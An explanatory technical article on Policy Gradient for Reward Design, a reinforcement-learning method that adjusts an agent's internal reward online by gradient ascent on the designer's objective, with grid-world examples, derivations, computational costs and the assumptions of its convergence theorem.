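# Online gradient-based reward design: adjusting an agent's internal reward while it acts

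## Why a designer might give an agent a reward other than the true objective

Online gradient-based reward design is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to act from numerical rewards. The designer wants the agent to score well on some objective but gives it a different reward to pursue, and keeps adjusting that reward by gradient ascent on the objective while the agent acts. Sorg, Singh and Lewis introduced Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD) in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010). To their knowledge, it was the first algorithm to improve a reward during a single agent's lifetime.

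In one example, the agent is a bird looking for worms on a three-by-three grid. Walls separate the rows except in the leftmost column, so each row is a dead-end corridor. One worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The state consists of the positions of the bird and the worm. At each time step the bird takes an action, either moving in one of four directions or trying to eat. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward is a number the bird receives at every step, here 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise, and the return is the total or average reward over time.

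Some agents also have a model, an estimate of which state will follow each action. With a model, the bird can plan by working through possible sequences of moves, adding up the predicted reward along each, and taking the first move of the best sequence. An agent without a model has to learn from experience which actions lead to reward.

### Two rewards in place of one

Normally, an agent plans or learns with the same reward that the designer uses to judge it. Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), separates these into two functions. The designer judges the agent by the objective reward, R_O, which is fixed as part of the problem. The agent plans or learns with the internal reward, R(·;θ), whose parameters θ the designer chooses. For the bird, θ might hold two numbers, the value of a worm and the value of making a move the bird has not made lately.

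The optimal reward problem is to find the θ that leads to the highest objective return. For an agent that runs indefinitely, Sorg, Singh and Lewis write it as

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\,U(\theta),\qquad U(\theta)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N}R_O(s_t)\;\middle|\;R(\cdot\,;\theta)\right]$$

Here s_t is the state at time t, and the condition after the bar means that the agent is running on the internal reward with parameters θ. R_O does not contain θ, so the parameters affect the objective return only by changing what the agent does and therefore which states it visits. The value of θ* therefore depends on both the agent and its environment.

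If the candidate rewards include the objective reward, the best candidate must, by definition, do at least as well as the objective reward. This does not establish how much better it would do, if at all, or whether a practical search would find it.

### From evolution to bounded agents

The idea began when Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which built-in reward would make a learning animal fittest across a range of environments. Evolutionary fitness plays the role of the designer's objective. In one of their simulated worlds, food lies in one corner and water in another, and the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. Fitness counts only the steps on which the agent is not hungry. The best of 3,240 candidate rewards nevertheless penalised thirst, as did every candidate that beat the best reward based on eating alone. The size of the penalty mattered a good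 deal, because some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent ate too little.

The next year, Singh, Lewis and colleagues used the same bird and corridors in a follow-up, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, but the bird could not see the worm until it stood on the same square. The bird learned a model of the world on the false assumption that its current observation contained everything relevant, so the model predicted worms wherever the bird had found them before. When rewarded only for eating, the bird got stuck and averaged about 1 worm over a life of 10,000 steps. A bird moving at random averaged about 60. The best internal reward the search found put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions the bird had not taken recently in its current state. With that reward, the bird averaged about 409 worms.

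Why should a reward for something the designer does not care about help so much? Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, replaced evolution with a human designer and proposed an answer: the internal reward makes up for the agent's limits. Suppose an agent could follow any policy whatever and pursued the objective reward perfectly. It would already obtain the highest expected objective return that anything can obtain, and no other reward could improve on that. A bounded agent is one that some limit, such as shallow planning, a wrong model or missing observations, keeps from behaving optimally. Only there is a gap for a different reward to close. (Potential-based shaping, an older way of modifying rewards that leaves the optimal policy unchanged, offers less to an agent that cannot reach the optimal policy in the first place.)

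It is less obvious that a bounded agent will gain from a different reward, as Sorg points out, because an agent that is bad at maximising one reward will generally be bad at maximising others. The case for it rests on experiments. In one, Sorg and colleagues let the bird see the worm and limited how far ahead it could plan. From the worst position the worm is six moves away and eating takes a seventh action, so a plan covering the current time step and seven more (a planning depth d of 7) always reaches a reward. With a shorter plan, every sequence of moves from some positions looks equally worthless, so the bird picks one at random. Adding a reward for actions not taken recently makes the bird search systematically instead.

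The benefit depended on how far ahead the bird could plan. With plans of eight steps or more, the objective reward was already optimal. With no planning, the bird moved randomly whatever its reward. Between those extremes, the internal reward helped greatly, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning would have helped a bird with the objective reward. Part of this gain may come from memory rather than from the reward itself, since the added term depends on the bird's history, which its planner does not otherwise use.

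The same paper describes a case where the agent's model is inaccurate. The bird's shortest route runs through a dark room of two squares that its location sensor cannot tell apart. With the objective reward, the bird kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes emerge on the other. It collected 0.0138 worms per step. The best internal reward penalised places where the model's predictions had failed and gave a bonus for rarely tried actions, which faded with experience. With this reward, the bird took the longer route around the room and collected 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoids the room.

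### Fish or bait

The clearest worked example, to which the memory objection does not apply, is in the second chapter of Sorg's thesis. A six-by-six grid has an endless supply of worms in the top right corner and an endless supply of fish in the bottom right, with barriers the agent must walk around. The agent can eat a worm where it finds it or carry it to the fish as bait, which it needs to catch one. The objective reward is 0.04 for eating a worm and 1.0 for a fish, so one fish is worth 25 worms. Fishing yields more reward in the long run if the round trip takes fewer than 25 steps, but it is much harder to learn because the agent has to carry its bait past many opportunities to eat it.

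This agent has no model. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the future reward for every action in every state and revises the relevant entry after each step. One time in ten it acts at random to explore. Its main limit is time. Sorg varied its lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and took the total objective reward over that lifetime as the objective return. The internal reward assigned a value from a grid between −1 and 1 to each of three conditions: the agent had just eaten a fish, a worm, or neither. The objective reward depends on the same conditions.

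The comparison was fairer than it might have been. Adding a constant to the objective reward does not change which lives the designer prefers, but it does change how a Q-learner explores at first, because the table starts at zero. So Sorg also searched for the best constant at each length of life, and compared the best internal reward with that. The internal reward won at every length, though only narrowly up to 25,000 steps. What it rewarded changed twice:

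| Length of life | Internal reward for a worm | Internal reward for a fish | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 steps | Slightly positive | None | Eats worms |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 steps | Strongly positive | Strongly negative | Eats worms and avoids fish |
| 26,000 steps and more | Strongly negative | Strongly positive | Fishes |

In the middle row, the best internal reward punishes the agent for catching fish, even though the designer values fish far above worms. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps, so the reward for fish hardly matters to an agent with a shorter life. An agent with 20,000 steps could learn, but it would die before the better catch made up for the time spent learning, so it does better if its internal reward keeps it eating worms. From 26,000 steps, learning to fish is worthwhile, and worms become a distraction. With the objective reward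 and its best constant, the agent did not switch to fishing until its lifetime reached about 40,000 steps, and beyond that point it still trailed the agent with the best internal reward by roughly 450 units of objective return.

Sorg also varied how often the agent acts at random. The more often it did so, the longer its life had to be before the best internal reward favoured fishing, because an agent that randomly eats on the way to the pond loses its bait. These results come from a toy world designed to bring out the effect, but they show that a good internal reward need not even rank outcomes as the designer does.

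### Searching with many lives, and with one

Researchers mostly found these rewards by exhaustive search. For each candidate, they simulated a new agent's whole lifetime, recorded the objective return, and averaged the result over many runs. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent had to open boxes to get food, and there were 54,000 candidate rewards. Testing each in 200 sampled environments, with lifetimes of up to 20,000 steps, required 10.8 million lifetimes and up to 216 billion time steps. They also repeated the search for several settings of the learner's parameters. They said they were not concerned with efficiency because they wanted to see what good rewards look like.

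Genetic search is less wasteful than exhaustive search. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, evolved small programs that compute a reward, keeping those whose agents did best in the food-and-water world. Using the same two inputs as the exhaustive search, hunger and thirst, the evolved reward did better because its values were not limited to a coarse grid. Adding irrelevant inputs slowed the search only a little. Every generation still required running new agents from scratch to test each candidate. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, came closer to PGRD by computing the gradient of an agent's fitness with respect to its reward from a trajectory of experience, though they wanted a reward that works across a distribution of tasks.

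A designer with one agent already at work in one environment cannot try out rewards this way, because without restarts, two candidate rewards never face the same starting conditions. Every step the agent spends under a poor reward lowers the objective return the designer wanted to raise. The only evidence is the single stream of observations, actions and objective rewards from the agent's run, so someone or something has to measure the objective reward while the agent is running. From this stream, the designer can hope to learn only a direction for a small change to θ that would probably have improved the objective return.

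### Policy gradients

Policy gradient methods estimate exactly such a direction. Take a single decision, with μ(a;θ) for the probability that the agent chooses action a and R_O(a) for the objective reward that follows. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R_O]=\sum_a R_O(a)\,\nabla_\theta\,\mu(a;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_O(a)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\mu(a;\theta)}{\mu(a;\theta)}\right]$$

The symbol ∇θ is the rate of change with respect to each parameter. The first step holds because θ changes how likely the actions are but not their consequences. The second step multiplies and divides by μ, which turns a sum over all possible actions into an average over the actions the agent takes. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient by acting, observing the objective reward, and multiplying it by the fraction on the right, without knowing how the environment produces rewards.

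Suppose the bird chooses between two corridors, with a worm in the upper one, and goes up with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 it goes up half the time, and the slope of p is 1/4. When it goes up, the estimate of the slope is 1 × (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. When it goes down, it finds no worm and the estimate is 0. The estimates average to the true slope, 1/4, but no single trial gives that value. Because the estimates are noisy, an algorithm that uses them has to take many small steps. Estimation is more complicated over a whole life, because a worm eaten now may result from a turn the bird took several steps ago.

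In most policy gradient methods, θ describes the policy directly. PGRD relies on the observation by Sorg and colleagues that a planner turns rewards into behaviour, so the parameters of the internal reward are also parameters of the policy. The agent must choose actions with some randomness, because if it always took the action that looked best, a small change in θ would usually leave its behaviour unchanged and occasionally change it abruptly. With that randomness, the gradient splits into two parts. The first is the effect of the policy on the objective return, which existing methods could already estimate. The second is the effect of the internal reward on the policy, which has to be computed by differentiating through the planning.

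## How the algorithm adjusts the reward at each step

PGRD runs inside the agent's ordinary cycle of planning and acting. It learns only θ, although the agent may be learning a model of its environment at the same time.

Each time step goes as follows:

1. The agent plans from its current observation with the current θ. Planning gives every available action a score, and a parallel calculation gives the gradient of each score with respect to θ.
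2. The agent chooses an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely.
3. The environment returns an objective reward and a new observation.
4. The agent shrinks its eligibility trace, a running sum that records how θ influenced its past choices, and adds the gradient for the choice it has just made.
5. The agent moves θ in the direction of the trace, by an amount proportional to the objective reward.
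6. The agent updates its internal state, a summary of its history on which the internal reward may depend.

### Planning with the current reward

The agent may not be able to see the whole state of the world, so PGRD works with its observation, o. Writing i for the internal state and a for the action, the internal reward is a weighted sum of features:

$$R(i,o,a;\theta)=\theta\cdot\phi(i,o,a)=\sum_k\theta_k\,\phi_k(i,o,a)$$

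The internal reward is a weighted sum of features. The designer chooses the features φ, and PGRD adjusts their weights θ. In one version of the bird experiment, Sorg and colleagues used four features. The first two were the objective reward and a constant. The third was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird was last on that square, and the fourth applied the same formula to the time since it last took that action there. The third feature is 0 for a square the bird visited one step ago and 0.9 for one it visited ten steps ago. With weights of (1, 0, 0, 0), the internal reward equals the objective reward, and most of their experiments started from that reward. A designer can also use a separate feature for every pair of observation and action, and the weights then form a table that can represent any reward over those pairs.

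To plan, the agent uses its model T(o′|o,a), the estimated probability of observing o′ after taking action a at o. It scores each action by looking d steps beyond the current one:

$$Q^{d}(o,a;\theta)=R(i,o,a;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{o'}T(o'\mid o,a)\,\max_{b}Q^{d-1}(o',b;\theta),\qquad Q^{0}(o,a;\theta)=R(i,o,a;\theta)$$

The score Q is the internal reward for acting now plus the best score available from wherever the action leads, with one step less to look ahead. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (Sorg's thesis counts the current step as well, so its horizon H is d + 1.)

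For example, an agent at junction A can go left to state L or right to state R. Each state's internal reward is a separate parameter, with θ = (0, 0.2, 0.1) for A, L and R. With d = 1 and γ = 0.95, going left scores 0 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 and going right scores 0.095.

The agent holds its internal state and θ fixed while it plans, which can distort the plan when the reward depends on history. Suppose the bird has not visited a certain square for ten steps. The planner adds the full bonus of 0.9 every time an imagined path crosses that square, even though most of the bonus would be gone if the bird really visited the square and then returned to it right away.

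Finally, the softmax policy turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\mu(a;\theta)=\frac{e^{\tau Q(a;\theta)}}{\sum_b e^{\tau Q(b;\theta)}}$$

The constant τ sets how strongly the agent favours high scores. Sorg and colleagues call it a temperature, though a larger τ makes the choice less random, the reverse of the usual convention. With τ = 10, the agent at the junction goes left with probability 0.72.

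### Differentiating through the plan

Sorg and colleagues calculated how each reward parameter affects the agent's choice of action by adapting a method from *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012; first presented in 2007). That method imitates an expert by finding a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. It uses gradient descent to adjust the reward's parameters until planning with that reward produces a policy that matches the expert's recorded choices, which requires differentiating through the planning. PGRD uses the same derivative to increase the objective return rather than to match an expert.

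The awkward part of the Q recursion is the maximum over actions. As long as one action is strictly the best, a small enough change in θ leaves it the best, so the derivative of the maximum is just the derivative of that action's score. (Exact ties need separate treatment.) The gradient therefore follows a recursion of the same form as planning:

$$\nabla_\theta Q^{d}(o,a;\theta)=\phi(i,o,a)+\gamma\sum_{o'}T(o'\mid o,a)\sum_b\pi^{d-1}(b\mid o')\,\nabla_\theta Q^{d-1}(o',b;\theta),\qquad \nabla_\theta Q^{0}=\phi$$

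Here π^{d−1} puts all its probability on the action that the planner ranks best with d − 1 steps left to look ahead. The features φ replace the reward because φ is the derivative of θ·φ with respect to θ. Neu and Szepesvári point out that one can compute the gradient one parameter at a time by treating the derivative of the reward as a reward. The component for θ_k is then the discounted amount of feature k that the agent expects to collect if it takes action a and follows its plan.

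At the junction, the plan for going left collects the reward for A now and the reward for L one step later, so its gradient is (1, 0.95, 0). The gradient for going right is (1, 0, 0.95). If the agent looked two steps ahead and L led to two more squares, only the better one would enter the gradient for going left, with a coefficient of 0.95², or about 0.90. The parameter for the other square would have no effect until its reward rose enough to change the plan.

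From the gradients of the scores, Sorg obtains the gradient of the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mu(a;\theta)=\tau\,\mu(a;\theta)\left[\nabla_\theta Q(a;\theta)-\sum_b\mu(b;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta Q(b;\theta)\right]$$

Dividing by μ(a;θ) gives the fraction that policy gradient methods multiply by the reward. This fraction equals the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action. The bracket is the difference between the effect of θ on the chosen action's score and its average effect on all the scores, weighted by the agent's probability of taking each action. A parameter that raises every score equally therefore has a gradient of zero.

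For the agent at the junction, the average gradient is (1, 0.685, 0.265). Subtracting this from the gradient for going left and multiplying by τ gives (0, 2.65, −2.65). Raising the reward at L or lowering it at R would make the agent more likely to go left. Changing the reward at A would make no difference because the agent receives it either way.

The 2010 paper omits the weights μ(b) from the sum in the policy gradient, presumably by mistake, since the thesis includes them in the same algorithm. Without them, the result for going left would be (−10, 0, −9.5), which would mean that the choice depends on the reward at A but not on the reward at L.

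This calculation doesn't require the agent's model to be accurate. If T had the two directions reversed, it would predict R after going left and L after going right. PGRD would then calculate that raising θ_R makes left more likely, which would be correct because the agent plans with the same faulty model. PGRD differentiates through the plan to find how to make an action more or less likely, and uses the objective reward, which comes from the world rather than the model, to determine which of the two to do.

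### Giving credit to earlier choices

PGRD gives credit to choices made several steps before a reward by means of the eligibility trace, z:

$$z_{t+1}=\beta z_t+\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\mu(a_t;\theta_t)}{\mu(a_t;\theta_t)}$$

In *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, Baxter and Bartlett (2011; first published in 2001) explain where such a sum comes from. The probability of a sequence of events is a product, with one factor for each choice the agent makes and one for each response from the environment. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's factors do not contain θ, so they disappear from the gradient, leaving one term for each choice. When a reward arrives, multiplying it by the sum of the terms so far gives credit to every choice that could have contributed to it.

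In a life without restarts, a plain sum would keep growing and the estimates would become noisier and noisier, because every new reward would also give credit to choices from the distant past that had nothing to do with it. Some methods clear the sum each time the agent returns to a particular state, but this works badly if the agent rarely returns there or cannot recognise the state when it does. Others keep only the terms for the last n steps, and have to store all of them so that they can remove the oldest. Shrinking the trace by a factor β at each step avoids both problems. The contribution of a choice made k steps before the latest one is multiplied by β^k. With β = 0.9 this factor falls below a tenth after 22 steps, and with β = 0.99 after 230. (The decay β is separate from the discount factor γ, which affects what the planner prefers but not how far back PGRD assigns credit.)

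Forgetting biases the gradient estimate, because a choice no longer gets proper credit for a reward that arrives very late. Baxter and Bartlett found that the estimate is close to the true gradient when 1/(1 − β) exceeds the environment's mixing time, which is roughly how long the effect of the starting position lasts. In the companion paper, *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation*, Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver (2011) report that the bias is proportional to the mixing time multiplied by 1 − β, while the variance grows as 1/(1 − β)². Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 would thus cut the bias to a tenth but multiply the variance by a hundred. Some bias is tolerable, because a small enough step still improves the average reward if its direction is within 90 degrees of the true gradient.

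How large β needs to be depends on the problem. Baxter and colleagues tested their estimates on a three-state problem where they could calculate the true gradient. Even with β = 0, which gives credit only to the latest choice, the estimated direction was indistinguishable from the true one, with a relative error of 7.7%. In that problem, an action affects the reward almost entirely through the next state. If the reward always came a step later, the agent would learn nothing with β = 0, because the trace would no longer contain the choice that affected the reward.

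### Updating θ

Once the agent has the objective reward r and the new trace, it changes the internal reward:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha_t\left(r_{t+1}\,z_{t+1}-\lambda\theta_t\right)$$

The step size α controls how far θ moves. The term λθ pulls the parameters towards zero so that they cannot grow without limit. Sorg and colleagues set λ to 0 in their experiments and instead kept both the parameters and the reward between −1 and 1.

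Suppose the agent at the junction goes left and receives no objective reward. The trace is now (0, 2.65, −2.65), but θ stays as it was because the trace is multiplied by zero. At L the agent has only one action available. It takes that action with probability 1 whatever θ is, so the step adds nothing to the trace, and with β = 0.9 the trace shrinks to (0, 2.38, −2.38). This time the agent receives an objective reward of 1. With a step size of 0.01 and λ = 0,

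$$\theta\leftarrow(0,\;0.2,\;0.1)+0.01\times 1\times(0,\;2.38,\;-2.38)\approx(0,\;0.224,\;0.076)$$

The next time the agent reaches the junction, it goes left with probability 0.80, up from 0.72.

From A, the agent cannot plan far enough ahead to reach the objective reward, which it received only after acting at L. PGRD has compensated by raising the internal reward for L itself, which the planner can take into account. The update changes θ only to make what the agent did more likely, so the new value for L does not estimate how much objective reward the agent receives there.

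A single update can also mislead. If the agent had gone right and then received the same reward, the gradient for that choice would have been (0, −6.85, 6.85), and the update would have cut the probability of going left from 0.72 to 0.44. The less likely choice produces the larger change. If both routes always gave a reward of 1, the updates would cancel out on average, since the agent goes left more often and moves θ less each time it does. But each visit would still change θ, even though neither route is better. Subtracting a fixed baseline from the objective reward leaves the average update unchanged and, as Baxter and Bartlett note, can reduce the noise if the baseline is well chosen. PGRD as published has no baseline.

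The size of these changes depends heavily on τ. Sorg and colleagues used τ = 100 for the bird. At the junction with its original rewards, that value would make the agent go right only about once in 13,000 visits. Going left would add almost nothing to the trace (0.007 for the parameter of L), while going right would add 95 to the parameter of R and subtract 95 from that of L. The agent would therefore learn almost nothing about this choice from most visits, but would change its reward abruptly after a rare right turn. Multiplying every internal reward by the same positive number affects the policy in the same way as multiplying τ by that number, so PGRD can also make the agent more or less random by changing the overall size of θ.

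The scale of the features also affects how much the reward changes at each step. Suppose the feature for L took the value 10 instead of 1, with θ_L at 0.02 so that the reward was still 0.2. The gradient with respect to θ_L would be ten times as large, and each unit of θ_L would change the reward ten times as much, so the same experience would change the reward for L a hundred times as much. Neu and Szepesvári avoid this with natural gradients, which measure the length of a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the parameters.

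Their experiments suggest that the difference can be large. In ten-by-ten grid worlds, plain gradient descent matched the expert's policy with an average error of 0.0011 using the original features. The error rose to 0.0256 when they mixed the features without losing information, and to 0.1377 when they added noise to the features, though results in the noisy case varied widely. The error with natural gradients never exceeded 0.0163. PGRD tries to raise an objective return rather than imitate an expert, but it also follows the plain gradient, so it has the same sensitivity to how the designer scales the features.

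### Changing θ at every step

PGRD takes its trace and update from OLPOMDP, an online policy gradient method. Bartlett and Baxter introduced OLPOMDP in *Stochastic Optimisation of Controlled Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* to raise an agent's average reward using a single run. Sorg and colleagues chose it because it is simple, and say that other policy gradient methods could replace it.

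Updating at every step makes poor use of each observation. On their three-state problem, Baxter and colleagues compared OLPOMDP with an offline method that estimates the gradient over many steps, then searches along that direction for the best distance to move. The offline method reached a near-optimal policy in about 100 steps of experience, while OLPOMDP needed about 1,000, even with the best of four fixed step sizes. Step sizes that shrank in proportion to 1/t made OLPOMDP intolerably slow. On the harder task of steering a puck around a plane, OLPOMDP was again much slower than the offline method and did not reliably find a good policy.

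But the offline method is less attractive than these figures suggest for a designer with a single agent already at work. To search along a direction, it has to run the agent with a series of trial parameters, some of which go too far. Baxter and colleagues also found that the search worked much better when every trial used the same sequence of random numbers, which is easy in a simulator but impossible for an agent that can't rerun its experience. OLPOMDP needs neither trial runs nor repeated random numbers, and its small steps limit the damage from a bad estimate before the next reward arrives.

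### What a step costs

Most of the computation in each step goes into planning and calculating the accompanying gradient. The simplest planner builds a tree of every possible sequence of actions and observations. With |O| observations, |A| actions and planning depth d, Sorg puts the tree's size at (|O||A|)^(d+1), which grows exponentially with d. If there are few enough observations, the agent can instead calculate Q⁰ for every observation-action pair, use the results to calculate Q¹, and continue up to Q^d, so that the computation grows only in proportion to d.

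In the bird's grid, nine squares and three possible places for the worm make 27 observations, and five actions bring the number of observation-action pairs to 135. At a planning depth of 6, the formula for the tree gives about 8 × 10¹⁴ branches, although most are impossible because the bird cannot jump across the grid. Working up from Q⁰ instead takes about 22,000 multiplications over six rounds, each of which combines every pair with up to 27 possible next observations.

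The gradient recursion covers the same pairs as planning, uses the same model and takes the same number of rounds. It also reuses the best actions the planner has already found. Each entry is a list with one number for each parameter, where planning needs a single number, so the gradient takes about as much computation per parameter as planning does. It takes about 87,000 multiplications with the bird's four features, and about 3 million with a separate parameter for each of the 135 pairs. Memory grows in the same proportion. Sorg's analysis assumes that the computation needed for the reward and its derivative also grows linearly with the number of parameters, which is true of a weighted sum.

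An agent could also estimate the gradient of its scores by changing each parameter slightly and planning again, which would take a similar amount of computation. Measuring each parameter's effect on the objective return this way would take at least one extra run per parameter, and usually many more because the returns are noisy. PGRD needs only one run, whether there are four parameters or 135.

Changing the reward also requires more planning. An agent with a fixed reward, a fixed model and no internal state can calculate its scores once and reuse them, but under PGRD it has to plan again whenever θ changes. With λ = 0, θ changes only when the objective reward is not zero, so the bird's parameters stay the same between worms. But if its reward depends on how recently it visited each square, the bird has to plan again at every step anyway.

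When the state space is too large for either way of planning, the agent can sample part of the tree. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) extended PGRD to planners that do this.

### Without planning, PGRD is OLPOMDP

At a planning depth of 0, the agent does not use its model. Its score for each action is the internal reward, θ·φ, and the gradient of that score is φ. PGRD is then the same algorithm as OLPOMDP with a softmax policy whose scores are weighted sums of features.

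For example, the policy that Baxter and colleagues used for their three-state problem scores each of two actions with its own weights on two features of the state, f₁ and f₂, and then applies a softmax with τ = 1. When the agent takes the first action, their gradient of the log-probability is the probability of the second action multiplied by (f₁, f₂, −f₁, −f₂). PGRD gives the same gradient if φ is (f₁, f₂, 0, 0) for the first action and (0, 0, f₁, f₂) for the second. At this depth, the reward is hardly a reward in the usual sense, because the agent doesn't add it up over time and is simply more likely to take actions with higher reward.

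With the rewards used at the junction, an agent at depth 0 would learn nothing. Both actions would have the score θ_A, so it would go each way half the time whatever the value of θ, and the gradient would always be zero. To learn which way to turn, the agent would need separate parameters for going left and right at A. An agent that looks one step ahead doesn't need these, because its planner uses the model to include the rewards at L and R when it scores the actions at A.

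Baxter and Bartlett had already recognised that an agent that chooses actions by looking ahead could use policy gradients. In the examples they discuss, the adjustable parameters belong to a function that estimates the value of each state. PGRD puts them in the reward, and the planner uses that reward to evaluate each choice. Raising θ_L after a success at L changes the agent's behaviour at A and at every other place from which its planner reaches L. One success therefore changes many decisions, and if the model incorrectly predicts which places lead to L, some of those decisions will change for no good reason.

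## What is proved about convergence

Sorg and colleagues state a theorem that θ converges under several conditions, even though PGRD changes it at every step using noisy estimates. Their experiments broke some of these conditions. Even if θ converges, the resulting internal reward may be far from the best one.

### The theorem

The theorem requires β to be at least 0 and below 1, λ to be above 0, and the step sizes to satisfy

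$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\alpha_t=\infty,\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\alpha_t^2<\infty$$

With probability 1, θ then converges to the set of stable equilibria of the differential equation

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=g_\beta(\theta)-\lambda\theta$$

Here g_β(θ) is the average of r·z, the objective reward times the trace, over an endless run with a fixed θ. It approximates the gradient of the objective return U(θ). The equation describes how θ would move if PGRD followed this average smoothly instead of jumping with each reward. At an equilibrium, g_β and the pull of λθ towards zero cancel. The equilibrium is stable if θ returns to it after a small push.

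The infinite sum of step sizes lets θ move as far as necessary from a bad starting point, and the finite sum of squares makes the accumulated noise die away. Steps of 1/t meet both conditions. Constant steps fail the second. Steps of 1/t² fail the first, so θ may not be able to move far enough.

Shrinking steps also help with a problem specific to online updates. Baxter and Bartlett point out that a single such update does not follow the gradient even on average, although the sum of the updates over a whole cycle of experience does. In PGRD, the trace also contains gradients from earlier values of θ. Once the steps are small, θ hardly changes over the period the trace covers, so the updates average out as if θ were fixed.

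Suppose the bird chooses the upper corridor, where the worm is, with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Raising θ always improves the return, so without λ, θ would grow forever. With λ = 0.01, θ stops near 3.33, where the slope p(1 − p) equals λθ. The bird then goes up 96.5% of the time, which is slightly worse than always going up.

Sorg and colleagues omit the proof and describe the result as a straightforward extension of Bartlett and Baxter's theorem about OLPOMDP. Sorg sketches the argument in his thesis. He treats the agent's internal state as part of the environment, which turns PGRD into OLPOMDP with a policy that comes from a planner. The remaining step is to check that this policy varies smoothly enough with θ.

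### What the assumptions rule out

The theorem applies to finite sets of environment states, actions, observations and internal states. For a fixed θ, the probability of moving from environment state s and internal state i to s′ and i′ is

$$p(s',i'\mid s,i;\theta)=\sum_{o,a}\mu(a\mid i;\theta)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Omega(o\mid s')\,\psi(i'\mid i,a,o)$$

The four factors are the probabilities of the agent's action, the environment's response, the resulting observation and the change in internal state. (The internal state must include whatever the agent uses to choose, such as its latest observation.)

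Sorg and colleagues assume that for every θ these probabilities have a unique stationary distribution, meaning a single set of long-run proportions of time that the agent spends in each combination of states. The objective return then does not depend on where the agent started. This assumption rules out a world with two rooms that the agent can enter but never leave, because the long-run return would depend on which room it entered. A world with one inescapable square can satisfy the assumption. But if the agent always ends up there, the long-run average is the same for every θ, so changing θ cannot improve it, even if the change delays the agent's arrival.

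The proof also assumes that the gradient of the internal reward is bounded. For a weighted sum of features, that gradient is φ, so the features must be bounded. Because the planner discounts future rewards, the gradient of its scores is then bounded too, and so is each term the softmax policy adds to the trace. The bound can still be very large. With features of length at most 1, d = 6, γ = 0.95 and τ = 100, a single term could be as long as about 1,200.

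The agent's model must stay fixed, though it need not be accurate. If the model changes, the same θ produces a different policy, so PGRD no longer has a fixed return U(θ) to maximize.

Finally, Sorg and colleagues assume that PGRD never lands on a value of θ where two future actions tie for the highest score. The planner uses the larger of the two scores, x and y. When they are equal, raising x raises the maximum by the same amount, but lowering x leaves it unchanged, so the gradient is undefined. The values of θ that produce such ties have zero total volume in the parameter space.

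That assumption can fail at the starting point, which is not random. Most of the bird experiments began with the objective reward, which is 0 for every action except eating a worm. A bird that cannot plan far enough ahead to reach the worm therefore starts with ties among its plans. Sorg suspects that the assumption is stronger than necessary. Neu and Szepesvári had shown that the gradient recursion still produces a subgradient at a tie (in this example, any slope between 0 and 1), and Sorg notes that related algorithms converge with subgradients. But he does not extend the PGRD proof to cover ties.

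### The gradient that θ follows

The 2010 paper defines the approximate gradient as the limit of the sum of r_t z_t, and the thesis repeats the definition. Unless the average is zero, that sum grows without limit. Baxter and Bartlett divide it by the number of steps:

$$g_\beta(\theta)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t z_t$$

For the bird at θ = 0, the sum grows by 1/4 per choice on average and reaches about 250 after 1,000 choices. The sum divided by the number of choices approaches 1/4, the true slope. The definition omits the factor of 1/T by mistake, but this does not affect the algorithm, which never computes the limit.

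Even with the correct definition, g_β generally differs from the true gradient because the trace decays. Suppose that every eleven steps an agent chooses between an objective reward of 0.5 immediately and a reward of 1 ten steps later. Waiting doubles the return. But by the time the larger reward arrives, the choice's contribution to the trace has been multiplied by β¹⁰, so g_β favours waiting only if β¹⁰ is greater than 0.5. PGRD therefore learns to wait with β = 0.95, where β¹⁰ is 0.60, but learns to take the smaller reward with β = 0.9, where it is 0.35.

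Both outcomes are consistent with the theorem. Sorg and colleagues write that the equilibrium will typically correspond to a local optimum of the return. With β = 0.9, however, PGRD moves steadily away from the better policy. β reduces noise, but in effect it also discounts the designer's objective reward. Baxter and Bartlett explain that g_β is still not exactly the gradient of a discounted return, because θ also affects how often the agent visits each state.

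This bias vanishes as β approaches 1. A higher β also adds noise, which can delay θ from settling but eventually averages out if the step sizes shrink. The bias changes the value θ settles at. For an agent that acts for only a few thousand steps, noise can be the bigger problem. Baxter and Bartlett's guideline for matching β to the mixing time is hard to apply because a designer rarely knows that time, and it changes as θ changes the policy.

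### The theorem and the experiments

The bird experiments departed from the theorem in several ways:

| Condition in the theorem | What Sorg and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| Step sizes shrink | Kept the step size constant throughout each run |
| λ is above 0 | Set λ to 0 and limited the parameters to between −1 and 1 |
| The model is fixed | Had the agent learn its model in two of the three bird experiments |
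| Internal states are finite | Counted steps since the last visit, with no upper limit, when using recency features |
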